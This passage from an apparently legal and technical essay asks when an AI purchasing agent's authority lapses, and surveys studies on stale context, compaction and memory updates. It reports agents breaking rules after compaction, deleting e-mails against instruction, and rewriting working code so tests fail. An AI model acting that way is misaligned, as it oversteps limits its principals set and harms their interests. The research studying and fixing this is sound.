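On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the temporary ban on Perplexity's Assistant. It held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers, because the users had done so with the Assistant's help. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent*, quote the court's description of the Assistant as "a tool, not a person". This fits the Restatement's comment, although the court was interpreting a hacking statute, not agency law. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects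 Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The August ruling stands, but it concerned only the temporary ban, and the court sent the case back to the district court.

If the Assistant is a tool, it doesn't need to inherit anything, because the user enters with the user's own permission. But the ruling depended on how Comet works, in that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court left open whether a provider's control over an AI agent could count as entry on other facts. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that AI agents increasingly run on their providers' computers. This matters especially for long tasks, because an AI agent that buys laptops for three weeks while the owner travels will probably run on a server. The owner's computer may be off for much of that time.

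Wu proposes that courts presume the provider shares the user's authorisation, wherever the software runs, as long as the AI agent is carrying out the user's task. The presumption would fail if the provider used the agent's visit for its own purposes. No court has yet adopted this rule, but it draws on a familiar principle of agency law, that delegated authority extends only as far as its purpose.

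Wu's test doesn't address errands that are out of date. Suppose the AI agent logs in to a supplier's website on 13 March and orders 25 laptops for the cancelled office. The agent isn't serving the provider's interests, so Wu's presumption would probably still cover the visit, and the supplier has no reason to object to a sale. The owner's password would work as it did on 2 March, but that isn't evidence that the owner still wants the laptops.

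## Noticing that circumstances have changed

A manager would probably learn about the cancelled lease from talk around the office, but the AI agent learns of it only through its tools or its harness. The agent can therefore miss the news even with full access to the mailbox, and a more capable model would not necessarily do better.

### Old results that stay in the context

A tool result captures its source at one moment, and the harness keeps sending that result to the model even after the source has changed. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) defines a stale observation as a result that is still in the context but no longer matches what reading the source again would return.

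Their example is an AI agent that maintains an online shop's files. The agent reads in a settings file that orders of 100 or more ship free. The threshold in the file then drops to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked about an order of 60, the agent says it doesn't qualify for free shipping, although under the current settings it does.

To measure the problem beyond that single demonstration, Liu and colleagues took 40 questions from HotpotQA, a public collection in which each answer depends on several documents. They saved the documents as files and altered facts that the answers relied on, such as a date or a name. As soon as an AI agent had read an altered passage, the test program restored the original, so the file was correct but the agent's context still contained the false version. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the original facts.

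With no help, Claude Sonnet 5 got 20 of the 40 questions wrong, GLM 5.2 got 25 wrong and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 16 wrong. All three answered every question correctly when nobody tampered with the files, so the questions weren't too hard.

The researchers then tried three remedies. One added a line to the agent's next tool result that named the changed file. This cut the errors across the three models from 61 to 40 out of 120. It may not have helped more because agents often didn't reopen the file. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reopened a file after the notice, but in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't. A stricter remedy required the agent to look at a before-and-after comparison before its answer was accepted. This left 15 errors but used about 70% more tokens than using no remedy.

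The third remedy, Concord, is a program that sits between the AI agent and its sources. It records where each tool result came from and monitors that source for changes. If the change is small, Concord corrects the old text in the context. If it is large, Concord removes the text and makes the agent read the source again. With Concord, the agents answered all 120 questions correctly. They used 46.4% fewer tokens than with the comparison method, but about 55% more than in runs where nothing changed. Someone must also write a connector for each kind of source.

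The experiment put a damaging change into every task, at the worst possible moment, so its error rate of about half is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary work. The prototype detects only edits made through one editing tool, and it doesn't revise summaries or plans that the agent has already based on the old text.

For the laptops, something like Concord could keep the agent's information about the supplier's prices and stock up to date. It wouldn't help with the lease, because the landlord's e-mail is a new message and the agent has no earlier reading of it to correct.

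### No sense of elapsed time

A manager returning from a week away knows that a week has passed, but a language model has no internal clock and has to infer the time from its context, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) explain in *AgentTime*. If a summary records a price quote without its date, the model can't tell whether the quote arrived this morning or two weeks ago.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three recent AI agents how long they had just spent on a task, using 23 tasks for each agent. When the agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could see the session's timestamps, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without timestamps and similar clues, it was off by a factor of 5.4, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were each off by about 2.6. Short exam questions caused most of the error for the two OpenAI models, and on the other tasks all three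 were within a factor of about two. A tool that reported elapsed time made the estimates almost exact.

A developer can easily tell an AI agent the time, but getting the agent to use that information is harder. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set period with a clock available, Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, and Fable 5.1 did so in 4%.

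Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested how AI agents decide whether to look something up again. In each conversation, an agent had already looked something up, and the user then asked a question that depended on it. The topics ranged from published regulations to share prices, and the time that passed before the user's last question varied. At least five people judged whether the agent should check again or answer from what it had, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear verdict.

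Random guessing scores 50% on the researchers' scale. The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none got past 65% with them. With timestamps, most models checked more often, even where people saw no need. One family of models mentioned timestamps in its written reasoning less than 4% of the time. A one-line reminder that time passes had little or no effect, but further training on similar cases brought large gains in the small models the researchers tried it on. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

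A model can also easily mishandle a deadline that the user mentions only once. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. The copies reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when they learned the limit only at the start, and in 97 when every message also gave the time remaining. The model could negotiate well enough, since it closed at least 98% of deals when the limit was a number of turns. Repeating the original limit without the time remaining didn't reliably help.

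The owner's "within three weeks" is a deadline of this kind. A harness that starts each run with "Today is 12 March, the instruction is ten days old and 11 days remain" would give the model information it can't work out for itself.

### Looking only where the task leads

Searching the mailbox for one supplier's name is efficient, but it misses the landlord's email. A manager scrolling through the same inbox would at least see the landlord's name and the subject line.

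*ARE* (2025), which describes a simulated environment for testing AI agents, explains that an agent's only signals from its surroundings are tool results and notifications. The developer chooses which events produce notifications. An agent that searches narrowly and gets no notifications has no sign that it is missing anything.

### What compaction leaves out

Sometimes the AI agent had the relevant fact but lost it during compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the model does not receive discarded information in later steps of the session.

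Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether AI agents still follow a rule after their history is compacted. Each session gave an agent a rule, such as never to e-mail anyone outside the company, followed by a stretch of unrelated work and then a request that would break the rule. Chen ran nine such tasks three times each on seven models from different families, which makes 189 episodes under each of seven conditions, or 1,323 in total. With the full history in view, no model broke the rule. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. With no rule, they did the forbidden thing in 47% of episodes, so compaction undid well over half of the rule's effect.

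The models differed widely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of episodes after compaction and GLM-5.1 in none. But GLM-5.1 owed its good result to the summaries it wrote. In a smaller test, it broke the rule in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Another model judged whether each rule had survived in the summary. Where it had, there were no violations in 90 episodes, and where it hadn't, the rate was 38%. (These figures include episodes with planted text meant to get the rule dropped.)

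Violations rose by 6 percentage points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, and by 50 for a company's own rules, such as a spending limit. The owner's £900 limit is a rule of the second kind. Chen used very short summaries, so these results overstate the problem for a harness that allows longer ones. The share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23% as the summary shrank from 300 words to 15.

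Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated something close to Summer Yue's inbox accident. They told an AI agent to suggest e-mails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but deleted e-mails afterwards in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. This makes Yue's explanation of her own case more plausible but can't confirm it. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes deleted e-mails even with the instruction in its context.

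Wang and colleagues found that only 17% of such instructions survived compaction on average, but that figure includes two crude methods that kept almost none, and the researchers had inserted the instructions into long conversations about other things. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real programming sessions in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* and found that 81% of users' requirements survived the next summary, which is probably closer to the survival rate in ordinary use. The summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

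Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An AI agent can also reread its files to recover much of what it was building, but an instruction about how to behave may exist only in the context. The losses accumulate because each summary draws on the one before. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth about two.

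These studies tracked rules, whereas the owner's words "for the new Leeds office" give a reason. A reason is at least as easy to lose, because the agent can place the next order without it. A summary that reads "buy 25 more laptops, maximum £900 each, by 23 March" contains everything needed to finish the purchase, but an AI agent working from it could read the landlord's e-mail and see no connection to the laptops.

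The fix adds fairly little overhead. Chen's harness copied the rules into a protected block and put them back after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens each time. Violations fell to zero, and in a separate check the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract the user's instructions and add them to the summary, which preserved over 90% of them. Both methods need a way to recognise what to protect, and Chen notes that his works only for rules that the harness can quote. The owner's message is one line long, so the simplest course is to keep it word for word.

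### Ways to detect a change

An AI agent with the reason still in its context has four main ways of finding out whether the reason still holds.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading sources again before an order | Changes in prices, stock and terms that the agent has seen before | News in places where it has never looked | An extra reading of each source and a short delay |
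| Subscribing to events | New messages and changes, soon after they occur | Any event that nobody put on the list | Work to set it up, and irrelevant text in the context |
| Checking the clock | Old information and approaching deadlines | What has changed, and any change in recent information | Almost nothing |
| Asking a person for the current position | News that nobody wrote down, including a change of mind | Whatever that person doesn't know | The person's attention, and time spent waiting |

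A second check is most useful just before the agent commits money. If the agent checks a price at nine and orders at four, the price can change in the seven hours between. It makes sense for the agent to reread the owner's instruction just before ordering too, so that the reason for it is fresh in the context when the agent decides.

With subscriptions, whether the agent is notified of a change depends on which events the subscription covers. ARE has three settings: the lowest notifies the agent only of messages from its user, the middle one also covers e-mails, other messages and calendar events, and the highest covers everything. *Gaia2* (2026) uses the same settings, and its harness inserts waiting notifications at the start of each step. On the middle setting, the harness would show the AI agent the landlord's e-mail before the afternoon's order. On the lowest, the agent wouldn't be notified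 of the e-mail but could still find it by browsing the inbox.

With a busy mailbox, the middle setting would fill the context window with hundreds of notifications about invoices and parking, bringing the next compaction closer. A narrower subscription, for messages from the landlord or messages that mention Leeds, avoids this but requires somebody to predict where the bad news will come from. An owner would face the same difficulty in trying to list every possible mishap in the instruction.

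An agent can work out from the clock that it last checked the mailbox six days ago. That gap is a reason to use one of the other methods, since the clock alone can't show that a lease has gone.

Only a question to a person can uncover a change of mind that the owner has kept private. The owner is travelling and may not answer, but somebody else at the firm could say whether the Leeds office is still opening. An AI agent that asked every morning would soon get replies from people who hadn't read the question, so it should save the question for the days when it is about to spend money. (An owner can also require fresh approval on fixed dates when first giving the permission.)

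### How much looking a reasonable agent does

Section 3.09(2) depends on what the agent "should reasonably conclude", but it doesn't specify how thoroughly the agent must check for changes first. Section 8.08 would point to the usual practice among AI agents, which is still unsettled.

In one version of the story, the AI agent orders 25 laptops on the afternoon of 12 March without having opened the landlord's e-mail. Suppose it has permission to read the whole mailbox, but its routine opens only suppliers' messages.

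The AI agent can search all 4,000 messages for "Leeds" in seconds, so it has less excuse for missing news about the office than a human manager who uses the mailbox only for quotations. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something has happened to the office since the order of 6 March, and that the firm would lose £6,000 reselling 25 unwanted laptops. A search that reliably found the news would be worth £60 on average and should cost pence. The same search would hardly be worth making before buying a £20 cable.

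Permission to open a mailbox doesn't make it proper to read everything in it. An owner who connected the mailbox so that the agent could collect quotations may not expect it to read sick notes and salary letters. Searching for "Leeds" stays much closer to the job than reading all the mail every day.

Hindsight is a more serious problem, because searching for "Leeds" seems obvious once we know the lease is gone. On the morning of 12 March, an agent could also have checked the firm's bank balance, the progress of recruitment or the health of the supplier, and having to check all of these before each order would make it useless. A sensible limit is to check the reasons the principal gave, and the owner gave only one, the new Leeds office.

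By that standard, a careful agent would have searched for news of the office before placing an order this large, and would have found the e-mail. The AI agent's authority to place the order had therefore lapsed, even though its routine did not include opening the message. Otherwise, a developer could prolong an AI agent's authority by building it to check less information. A court might still be more lenient, particularly if the owner had set up the routine and knew how narrow it was.

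Under this standard, the authority would have continued if the landlord had written only to the owner's private address, because no search of the firm's mailbox would have found the news. If the e-mail had reached the firm's mailbox but referred only to "Unit 4, Canal Wharf", a search for "Leeds" would have missed it. A manager who had visited the building would recognise the address, but the AI agent would have had to look it up beforehand, and it is hard to say whether a careful buyer of laptops would do that.

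## Connecting a change to the instruction it undermines

Suppose the AI agent opens the right e-mail on 12 March, but the news is less direct than a cancelled lease. The building's manager writes that the Leeds premises failed their fire inspection the day before, without mentioning laptops, the lease or the opening date. The agent still has 25 laptops to buy, and it has to work out whether the failed inspection affects the purchase.

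Under § 3.09(2), an agent that has read both messages can't use its failure to connect them as an excuse. But the connection takes several steps. A failed inspection might keep people out of the building, and the Leeds staff might then start late. The owner might therefore not want to spend up to £22,500 on their laptops yet. A manager would infer these steps almost without thinking, though neither message contains them.

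The conclusion becomes less certain with each step. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the failure delays the opening past 23 March, and a 60% chance that the owner would then put off the order. The chance that the owner would no longer assent is then about 30%, which is a reason for doubt but hardly enough to "conclude" anything. The chance of a delay past 23 March would be close to 100% if the inspectors had closed the building until June, and close to zero if the only fault were a missing sign on a fire door.

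### The reasons behind an instruction

The owner's message contains an action (buy 40 laptops), limits on price and time, and a reason (the new Leeds office). It also rests on assumptions that the owner had no reason to write down but that must be true for the purchase to serve its purpose.

| What the owner assumed | What depends on it | Effect if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The firm will have an office in Leeds | The whole purchase | The stated reason is gone |
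| People can use the office from about 23 March | The deadline | The firm can probably wait |
| About 40 people will work there | The number of laptops | The firm needs more or fewer |
| Those people don't already have laptops | The number of laptops | The firm needs fewer, or none |
| Somebody can take in a delivery at the building | The delivery address | The laptops must go elsewhere |

The failed inspection threatens the opening date and perhaps the delivery. A long enough delay might lead the firm to give up the building, which would remove the stated reason for the purchase and with it the case for buying anything. The inspection has no bearing on whether the staff already have laptops, so the agent needn't reconsider that. A laptop shortage at the supplier would threaten the purchase without affecting the office.

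An action can have more than one reason. If the mailbox contains 40 signed job offers with a start date of 23 March, and the new staff can work from home until the office opens, they need laptops on that date with or without the office. An agent would be wrong to drop the laptop purchase as soon as one reason for it no longer holds.

Listing assumptions avoids some of the trouble of listing every possible mishap, because a single assumption, such as that people can use the office, covers a fire, a flood, a failed inspection and a dispute over the keys. The harness could have the model write the list on 2 March and store it with the owner's message. Later, the model would need only general knowledge to see that a failed inspection threatens the opening date. The list would be largely guesses about what the owner had in mind, so the owner should have a chance to correct it before leaving.

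### Changes that nobody spells out

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models draw this kind of inference. They call the situation an implicit conflict, which occurs when a later observation, combined with general knowledge about the world, makes an earlier belief untenable, but nobody in the conversation has denied the belief, corrected it or marked it as out of date. In their main example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a broken leg.

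In a direct conflict, both observations concern the same fact. For example, a user who said they live in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, the new observation changes one fact, which then affects another, just as the broken leg affects the cycling. The fire inspection creates a propagated conflict because it concerns a building's safety and affects the laptops only through the opening date.

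The benchmark has 400 scenarios, half of each type, on more than 100 everyday topics. Language models wrote the two observations and turned each into a conversation, and human experts reviewed and edited the results. The researchers then buried the two conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Each scenario comes with three test questions, for a total of 1,200:

- *State resolution* asks outright whether the old belief still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work.
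- *Premise resistance* takes the old belief for granted. The tester asks for a maintenance plan, since the user rides a bike every day, and the model should object.
- *Implicit policy adaptation* makes an open request, such as a commuting plan for the week, without mentioning the bike or the leg.

Chao and colleagues tested nine models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4 and its smaller nano version, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B, MiniMax-M2.5 and two sizes of Qwen3.5. They also tested five memory systems, which store and retrieve past conversations for a model, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14, with 55.2% of its answers correct. The results table on the project's code page, icedreamc's *STALE and CUP-Mem*, adds Claude Opus 4.6, at 28.3%.

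| System (% correct) | Overall | Asked outright: direct | Asked outright: propagated | False premise: direct | False premise: propagated | Open request: direct | Open request: propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.3 | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.3 | 50.5 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 36.5 |
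| LightMem (best memory system) | 17.8 | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
| CUPMem (the researchers' prototype) | 68.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 |

The false-premise columns matter most for the laptop example because the message of 2 March presupposes the Leeds office, and the harness resends that message to the model on every call. When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually tell that a belief was out of date, but it usually went along with the same belief when the question assumed it. On propagated conflicts, it objected to the false premise in only 14% of cases, and no other model in the table reached 10%.

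In the open requests, LightMem retrieved the later observation in 67.8% of cases and still gave a wrong answer in 78.6% of those. When a new observation came in, the system usually had the old one among its closest matches, but it flagged only 3.3% of those old entries for an update. As a result, both versions stayed in memory with nothing to mark which was current.

CUPMem settles that question when the news arrives. For each new observation, it searches for older entries that the change might affect, including entries on other subjects, and uses a model to decide whether to keep, retire or replace each one. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. CUPMem did worse on open requests, scoring 32% and 43%. Placing the next order is more like an open request than a question about the office, so an AI agent with this memory could correctly report that the opening was in doubt and still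 buy the laptops.

Some of the benchmark's answers are debatable. In one propagated example, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The expected conclusion is that the user has left Portland, but they might be on holiday. A model that drew conclusions this freely would do well on STALE but would also decide too easily that an owner had abandoned Leeds. The grading looks sounder, since the small Gemini model that judged the answers agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time.

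STALE tests memories about users, so it covers only part of what an AI agent on an errand has to do. In STALE, users report changes in their own lives, whereas the news about Leeds comes from a building manager who doesn't know about the laptops. More importantly, an instruction calls for action, unlike a remembered fact about cycling, and a model may keep following the instruction for that reason.

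### Results on later models

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, ran all 400 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 39.5% without further help. On propagated conflicts, it scored 29% when asked directly, 12.5% when given a false premise and 49% on open requests.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Gemini's 55.2%, because Sonnet 5 saw only excerpts that a search program had picked from the history, whereas Gemini read all of it. The search found both the old and the new statement in only 58% of scenarios, so Sonnet 5 often lacked the evidence it needed. Even so, false premises were again the hardest to handle.

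Sun and He then added a check on each draft answer before the user saw it, which raised the score to 73.6%. A second judge from a different developer gave almost the same result. On a harder set of 120 scenarios that another model wrote, the check did not improve accuracy.

### When the outdated text is an instruction

Programming teams often forget to update the instruction files that their AI agents load, so the instructions go out of date. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a survey of 441 company code repositories in which nobody had changed 73.8% of these files since first saving them. They also describe a case at Supabase, a database company, which moved its dashboard to version 19 of a software library. For 13 days afterwards, an instruction file still listed the dashboard as using version 18 and contained an instruction for AI agents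 to skip the newer techniques.

To measure the effect, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects. In each, the instruction file prescribed one convention and the existing code consistently followed another. For instance, the file might prescribe Python's "print" command for reporting progress, while every module used Python's logging system. Two AI agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol, had to add a feature to each project, which meant making four or five choices between the conventions. Each agent did every project twice under each of two conditions, for a total of 320 runs.

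In the runs without extra guidance, 90.1% of the choices followed the outdated file, 4.2% followed the code, and the rest matched neither. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. In one reply, it listed four existing modules and reported that they "go against CLAUDE.md", as though the code were at fault.

Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote working code to match the file, typically removing about 200 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

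In the other condition, the researchers added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, saying that when documentation and code disagree, the agent should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs, neither rewrote existing code, and every test passed.

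In the laptop example, Claude Code's behaviour would be the more worrying kind. A purchasing agent that behaved the same way would order the laptops and add a note that the Leeds building had failed its inspection, so the owner would find out only after the agent had spent the money.

### Why the instruction wins

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The harness presents the instruction file as an instruction, while the code arrives as output from a file-reading tool. Claude Code includes the line "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior" with the file, although Codex CLI has no such line and followed the file even more often. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a stranger can't take control of an AI agent by hiding commands in a web page. The same ranking also favors outdated lines in the instruction file.

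The results fit this explanation. Both agents followed the file even when they had read the code, and the added sentence, which had the authority of an instruction, reversed the outcome. But the sentence would probably have worked under other explanations too, since it told the agents exactly what to do in the case they faced. Xu and Wu varied only this sentence. A better test would compare how agents respond to the same outdated text when it is given as an instruction and when it appears in tool output.

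The ranking is sound for commands. If a stranger e-mails the firm to say "stop buying laptops", the AI agent shouldn't obey. But the building manager's e-mail is evidence about the world, not a command, and the agent can take it into account without taking orders from the sender. The same distinction applies in agency law, where a landlord can't revoke a manager's authority but can cause it to lapse.

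Xu and Wu suggest a related distinction between rules and descriptions for training models. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule the agent should follow, while "We use print for progress messages" describes the code, so the agent can check whether it is true. The owner's message contains both. "Buy 40 laptops" is a direction, but "for the new Leeds office" describes the firm's plans, and the AI agent can check that description against what it finds in the mailbox.

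### The file might be a plan

The agents' behaviour may not be a mistake. A team moving from print to logging might change the instruction file first, so that all new code uses logging while people gradually convert the old modules. The file would then describe the style the team intends the code to have, and an agent that copied the old modules would undo the team's work. Claude Code's remark that the modules went against the file would be correct.

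In Xu and Wu's projects the file was always the outdated source, but the agents had little way to know that. The feature requests didn't mention conventions, and each kind of choice appeared in both directions across the projects, so the agents couldn't assume one convention was generally better. A new employee who found a written rule and code that breaks it might well follow the rule too. The added sentence works because the user has decided in advance which source the agent should follow. In a project partway through a planned change, the same sentence would lead the agent to the wrong choice.

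An earlier experiment somewhat weakens this defence. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a written engineering standard and code that contradicted it. The agents followed the standard on every contested decision in 39 trials. When the standard instead called for the worse practice and the code showed the better one, the agents still followed the standard. They did so even when it had them divide sums of money in a way that can introduce rounding errors, a practice a team is unlikely to be moving towards on purpose.

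The owner's errand is easier than the programming case in one respect, because the AI agent knows that the instruction came before the change. The owner wrote on 2 March and the building failed its inspection on 11 March, so the message can't be a plan for dealing with the failure. An agent working on code can sometimes work out the order from the project's change history, which records when each line last changed.

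The owner could also borrow Xu and Wu's remedy by adding a line such as "if the reason for this purchase no longer holds, treat that as more important than the deadline." The model would then have an instruction that supports acting on the news from Leeds. But Xu and Wu's sentence addressed a plain contradiction between two texts, and the building manager's e-mail doesn't contradict the owner's message. The model would have to infer that the reason no longer holds before the line could help.

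### Holding the new fact and using the old one

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, studied a simpler task that models can still fail. They gave a model several successive values for the same thing, such as a user's preferred diet, and asked for the current one while the whole history was in the context window. They call the error of answering with an earlier value "stale binding".

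In a basic version, 331 of the small model Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors were earlier values of the right item. The model had almost no trouble with long texts that didn't contain repeated updates. More capable models handled many more updates but also failed on complicated records. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations, in which parcels in a warehouse, for example, were moved repeatedly, and asked what was in a given slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though Opus ran out of space before answering in nine cases. Both answered all 40 correctly when given a summary of the final state.

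To find out whether the model had lost the new value, the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose internals are open to inspection. They used a probe, a small program trained to read the model's internal state. When the model answered with an old value, the probe gave the current one an average probability of about 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama. With the labels shuffled as a control, it fell to 3–6%. So the new value could still be read from the model's internal state while the model gave the old one.

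A probe can detect information that doesn't affect what the model does next, so the probe result doesn't prove that the model could use the answer. Attention measurements suggest where the selection goes wrong. Attention is the weight a language model assigns to each earlier part of the text when it produces its next word. In Qwen, the share of attention on old values was about 19 percentage points higher when the model got the answer wrong.

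A simplified mathematical model shows how this can happen. Suppose the model copies one of the values it has seen, and the chance of copying each equals its attention weight. If the current value has the score s₀ and the k old values have scores s₁ to sₖ, the chance of copying the current one is

e^(s₀/T) / (e^(s₀/T) + e^(s₁/T) + … + e^(sₖ/T)),

where T is a constant that sets how strongly differences in score count. If all the scores are equal, this comes to 1/(k+1), or one half with a single old value and one fifth with four. Each further old value takes some of the weight, even though the current value is as easy to find as before.

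Qwen gave the old value more often when a mention of it appeared closer to the question, even though the mention described the value as out of date. Reordering the same messages this way raised its rate of old answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o, an older but larger model, made no such errors in either order.

This complicates the advice to keep the owner's message word for word and repeat it before each order. The repetition preserves the reason for the purchase, but it also puts "the new Leeds office" beside the decision, while the news about the inspection may be thousands of words further back. A well-designed harness would place the news next to the message. Guo and colleagues tried something similar by stating the current value just before the question, which raised accuracy from 16% to 99% in one small Qwen model and from 42% to 65% in Llama-3.1-8B. Their method required a program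 that had already identified the current value.

They also got a more reassuring result in 24 procurement and scheduling scenarios, where users revised their constraints along the way and only one action was best at the end. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, each chose that action in 88 to 95 of 96 attempts. If the owner had written to change the budget, a current model would probably use the new figure. But in all these tests, the history stated every change to the item in question, whereas nothing in the mailbox mentions a change to the laptop order.

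### Recording what depends on what

The AI agent could store the assumptions in the table above in its memory and link each one to the plans that depend on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe such a system. The idea goes back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which recorded the reasons for each belief and withdrew the belief when those reasons no longer held.

PACMI stores memories as points in a network. A link marked "supports" runs from a fact to a claim, and a link marked "used by" runs from a claim to a decision. In the laptop example, the fact that the Leeds building will be ready by 23 March might support the claim that the staff need laptops by then, and the plan to order 25 laptops uses that claim.

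When the building manager's e-mail arrives, a language model compares it with each stored memory. If the model classifies the e-mail as replacing the fact about the building, PACMI marks that fact as superseded and follows the links from it. The claim about the staff becomes "needs verification". The plan becomes "historical only", so the agent can still look it up but should no longer act on it. A note that the Leeds technician wants identical machines stays active because it doesn't depend on the building being ready. A system that searched for similar wording might have retired the note too, because it mentions Leeds.

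Before answering a question, PACMI also checks whether the question assumes a superseded fact. If so, it gives the model both the old fact and the new one.

The researchers tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each. It made 3 errors in 300 answers, while the best of the other systems made 29. PACMI's whole advantage came from questions with a false premise, the type on which models did worst in STALE. A system that rewrote its memories in place did badly for a different reason, because it could answer only 42% of questions about the past. An owner who asks in April why the firm bought 15 laptops for Leeds would want the original records.

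The evidence for following the links is weaker. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Without the check for false premises, it made 50 errors on the 100 false-premise questions alone. Each case had only six memories and the model could see five at a time, so it nearly always saw the new evidence even without following the links. The links might matter more for an agent with thousands of memories, but the experiment couldn't show that.

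A larger limitation is that the researchers linked the memories by hand, always in the same chain of three. The test therefore didn't show whether PACMI could find the links itself, or whether it would wrongly retire plans in a more complex network. The rules also ignore how serious a change is. Once the model decides that the e-mail replaces the fact about the building, the plan loses its force, whether the inspectors closed the premises for months or only asked for a new sign. PACMI also retires a plan when one of its supports fails, even if another, such as the 40 job offers, would be reason enough to buy the laptops.

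*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the links after the change has happened, so nobody has to record them beforehand. Its system serves an AI agent that rejoins a team after an absence. It first scans everything that happened in the meantime for events that might affect what the agent remembers, erring on the side of including too much. A second step examines each pair of event and memory and decides whether the event undermines the memory. For example, a new destination would undermine an earlier train recommendation, even if nobody has mentioned the train since.

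The test used the propagated conflicts from STALE, rewritten as absences and returns. TRACE scored 88.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, 54.4% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 52.3% with a large Qwen3.5 model. The best of the simpler methods in the main comparison scored 70.3%, 26.9% and 30.0% respectively. TRACE needed about 2.3 times as many tokens as those methods. In a smaller comparison with the Qwen model, CUPMem scored 80.6% to TRACE's 58.9%, but used four times as many tokens as TRACE.

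The check that Sun and He added to Claude Sonnet 5 lists the facts that have changed and tests the finished draft against each. Reading the draft for outdated claims is less effective, because a draft can depend on a fact without stating it. For example, an order for 25 laptops at £860 each can depend on a fact about a building without mentioning the building. When GPT-5.5 read drafts for outdated claims, it found 88% of them in answers to direct questions but only 38% in answers to open requests.

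The check also found problems where there were none. Its most accurate version altered 80% of answers when nothing had changed, mostly by adding a question for the user. A version that could only make corrections altered 3% and scored 72.3%, barely lower than before. Either version could link the failed inspection to the order of 12 March. That would show the AI agent that the opening date was in doubt, but not by how much.

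## Choosing to continue, ask or stop

Suppose the AI agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the owner no longer assents to the purchase because of the failed fire inspection. That is too low to conclude that its authority has lapsed, but high enough to matter when the remaining 25 laptops would cost £21,500, at £860 each. The agent can place the order, write to the owner and wait for a reply, or stop.

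### A simple model of the choice

A short calculation illustrates what the choice depends on, though no court decides cases this way. Let p be the chance that the owner would no longer assent, L the loss if the agent orders the laptops anyway, D the loss if it stops although the owner still wants them, and c the burden of asking, mostly the owner's time and patience.

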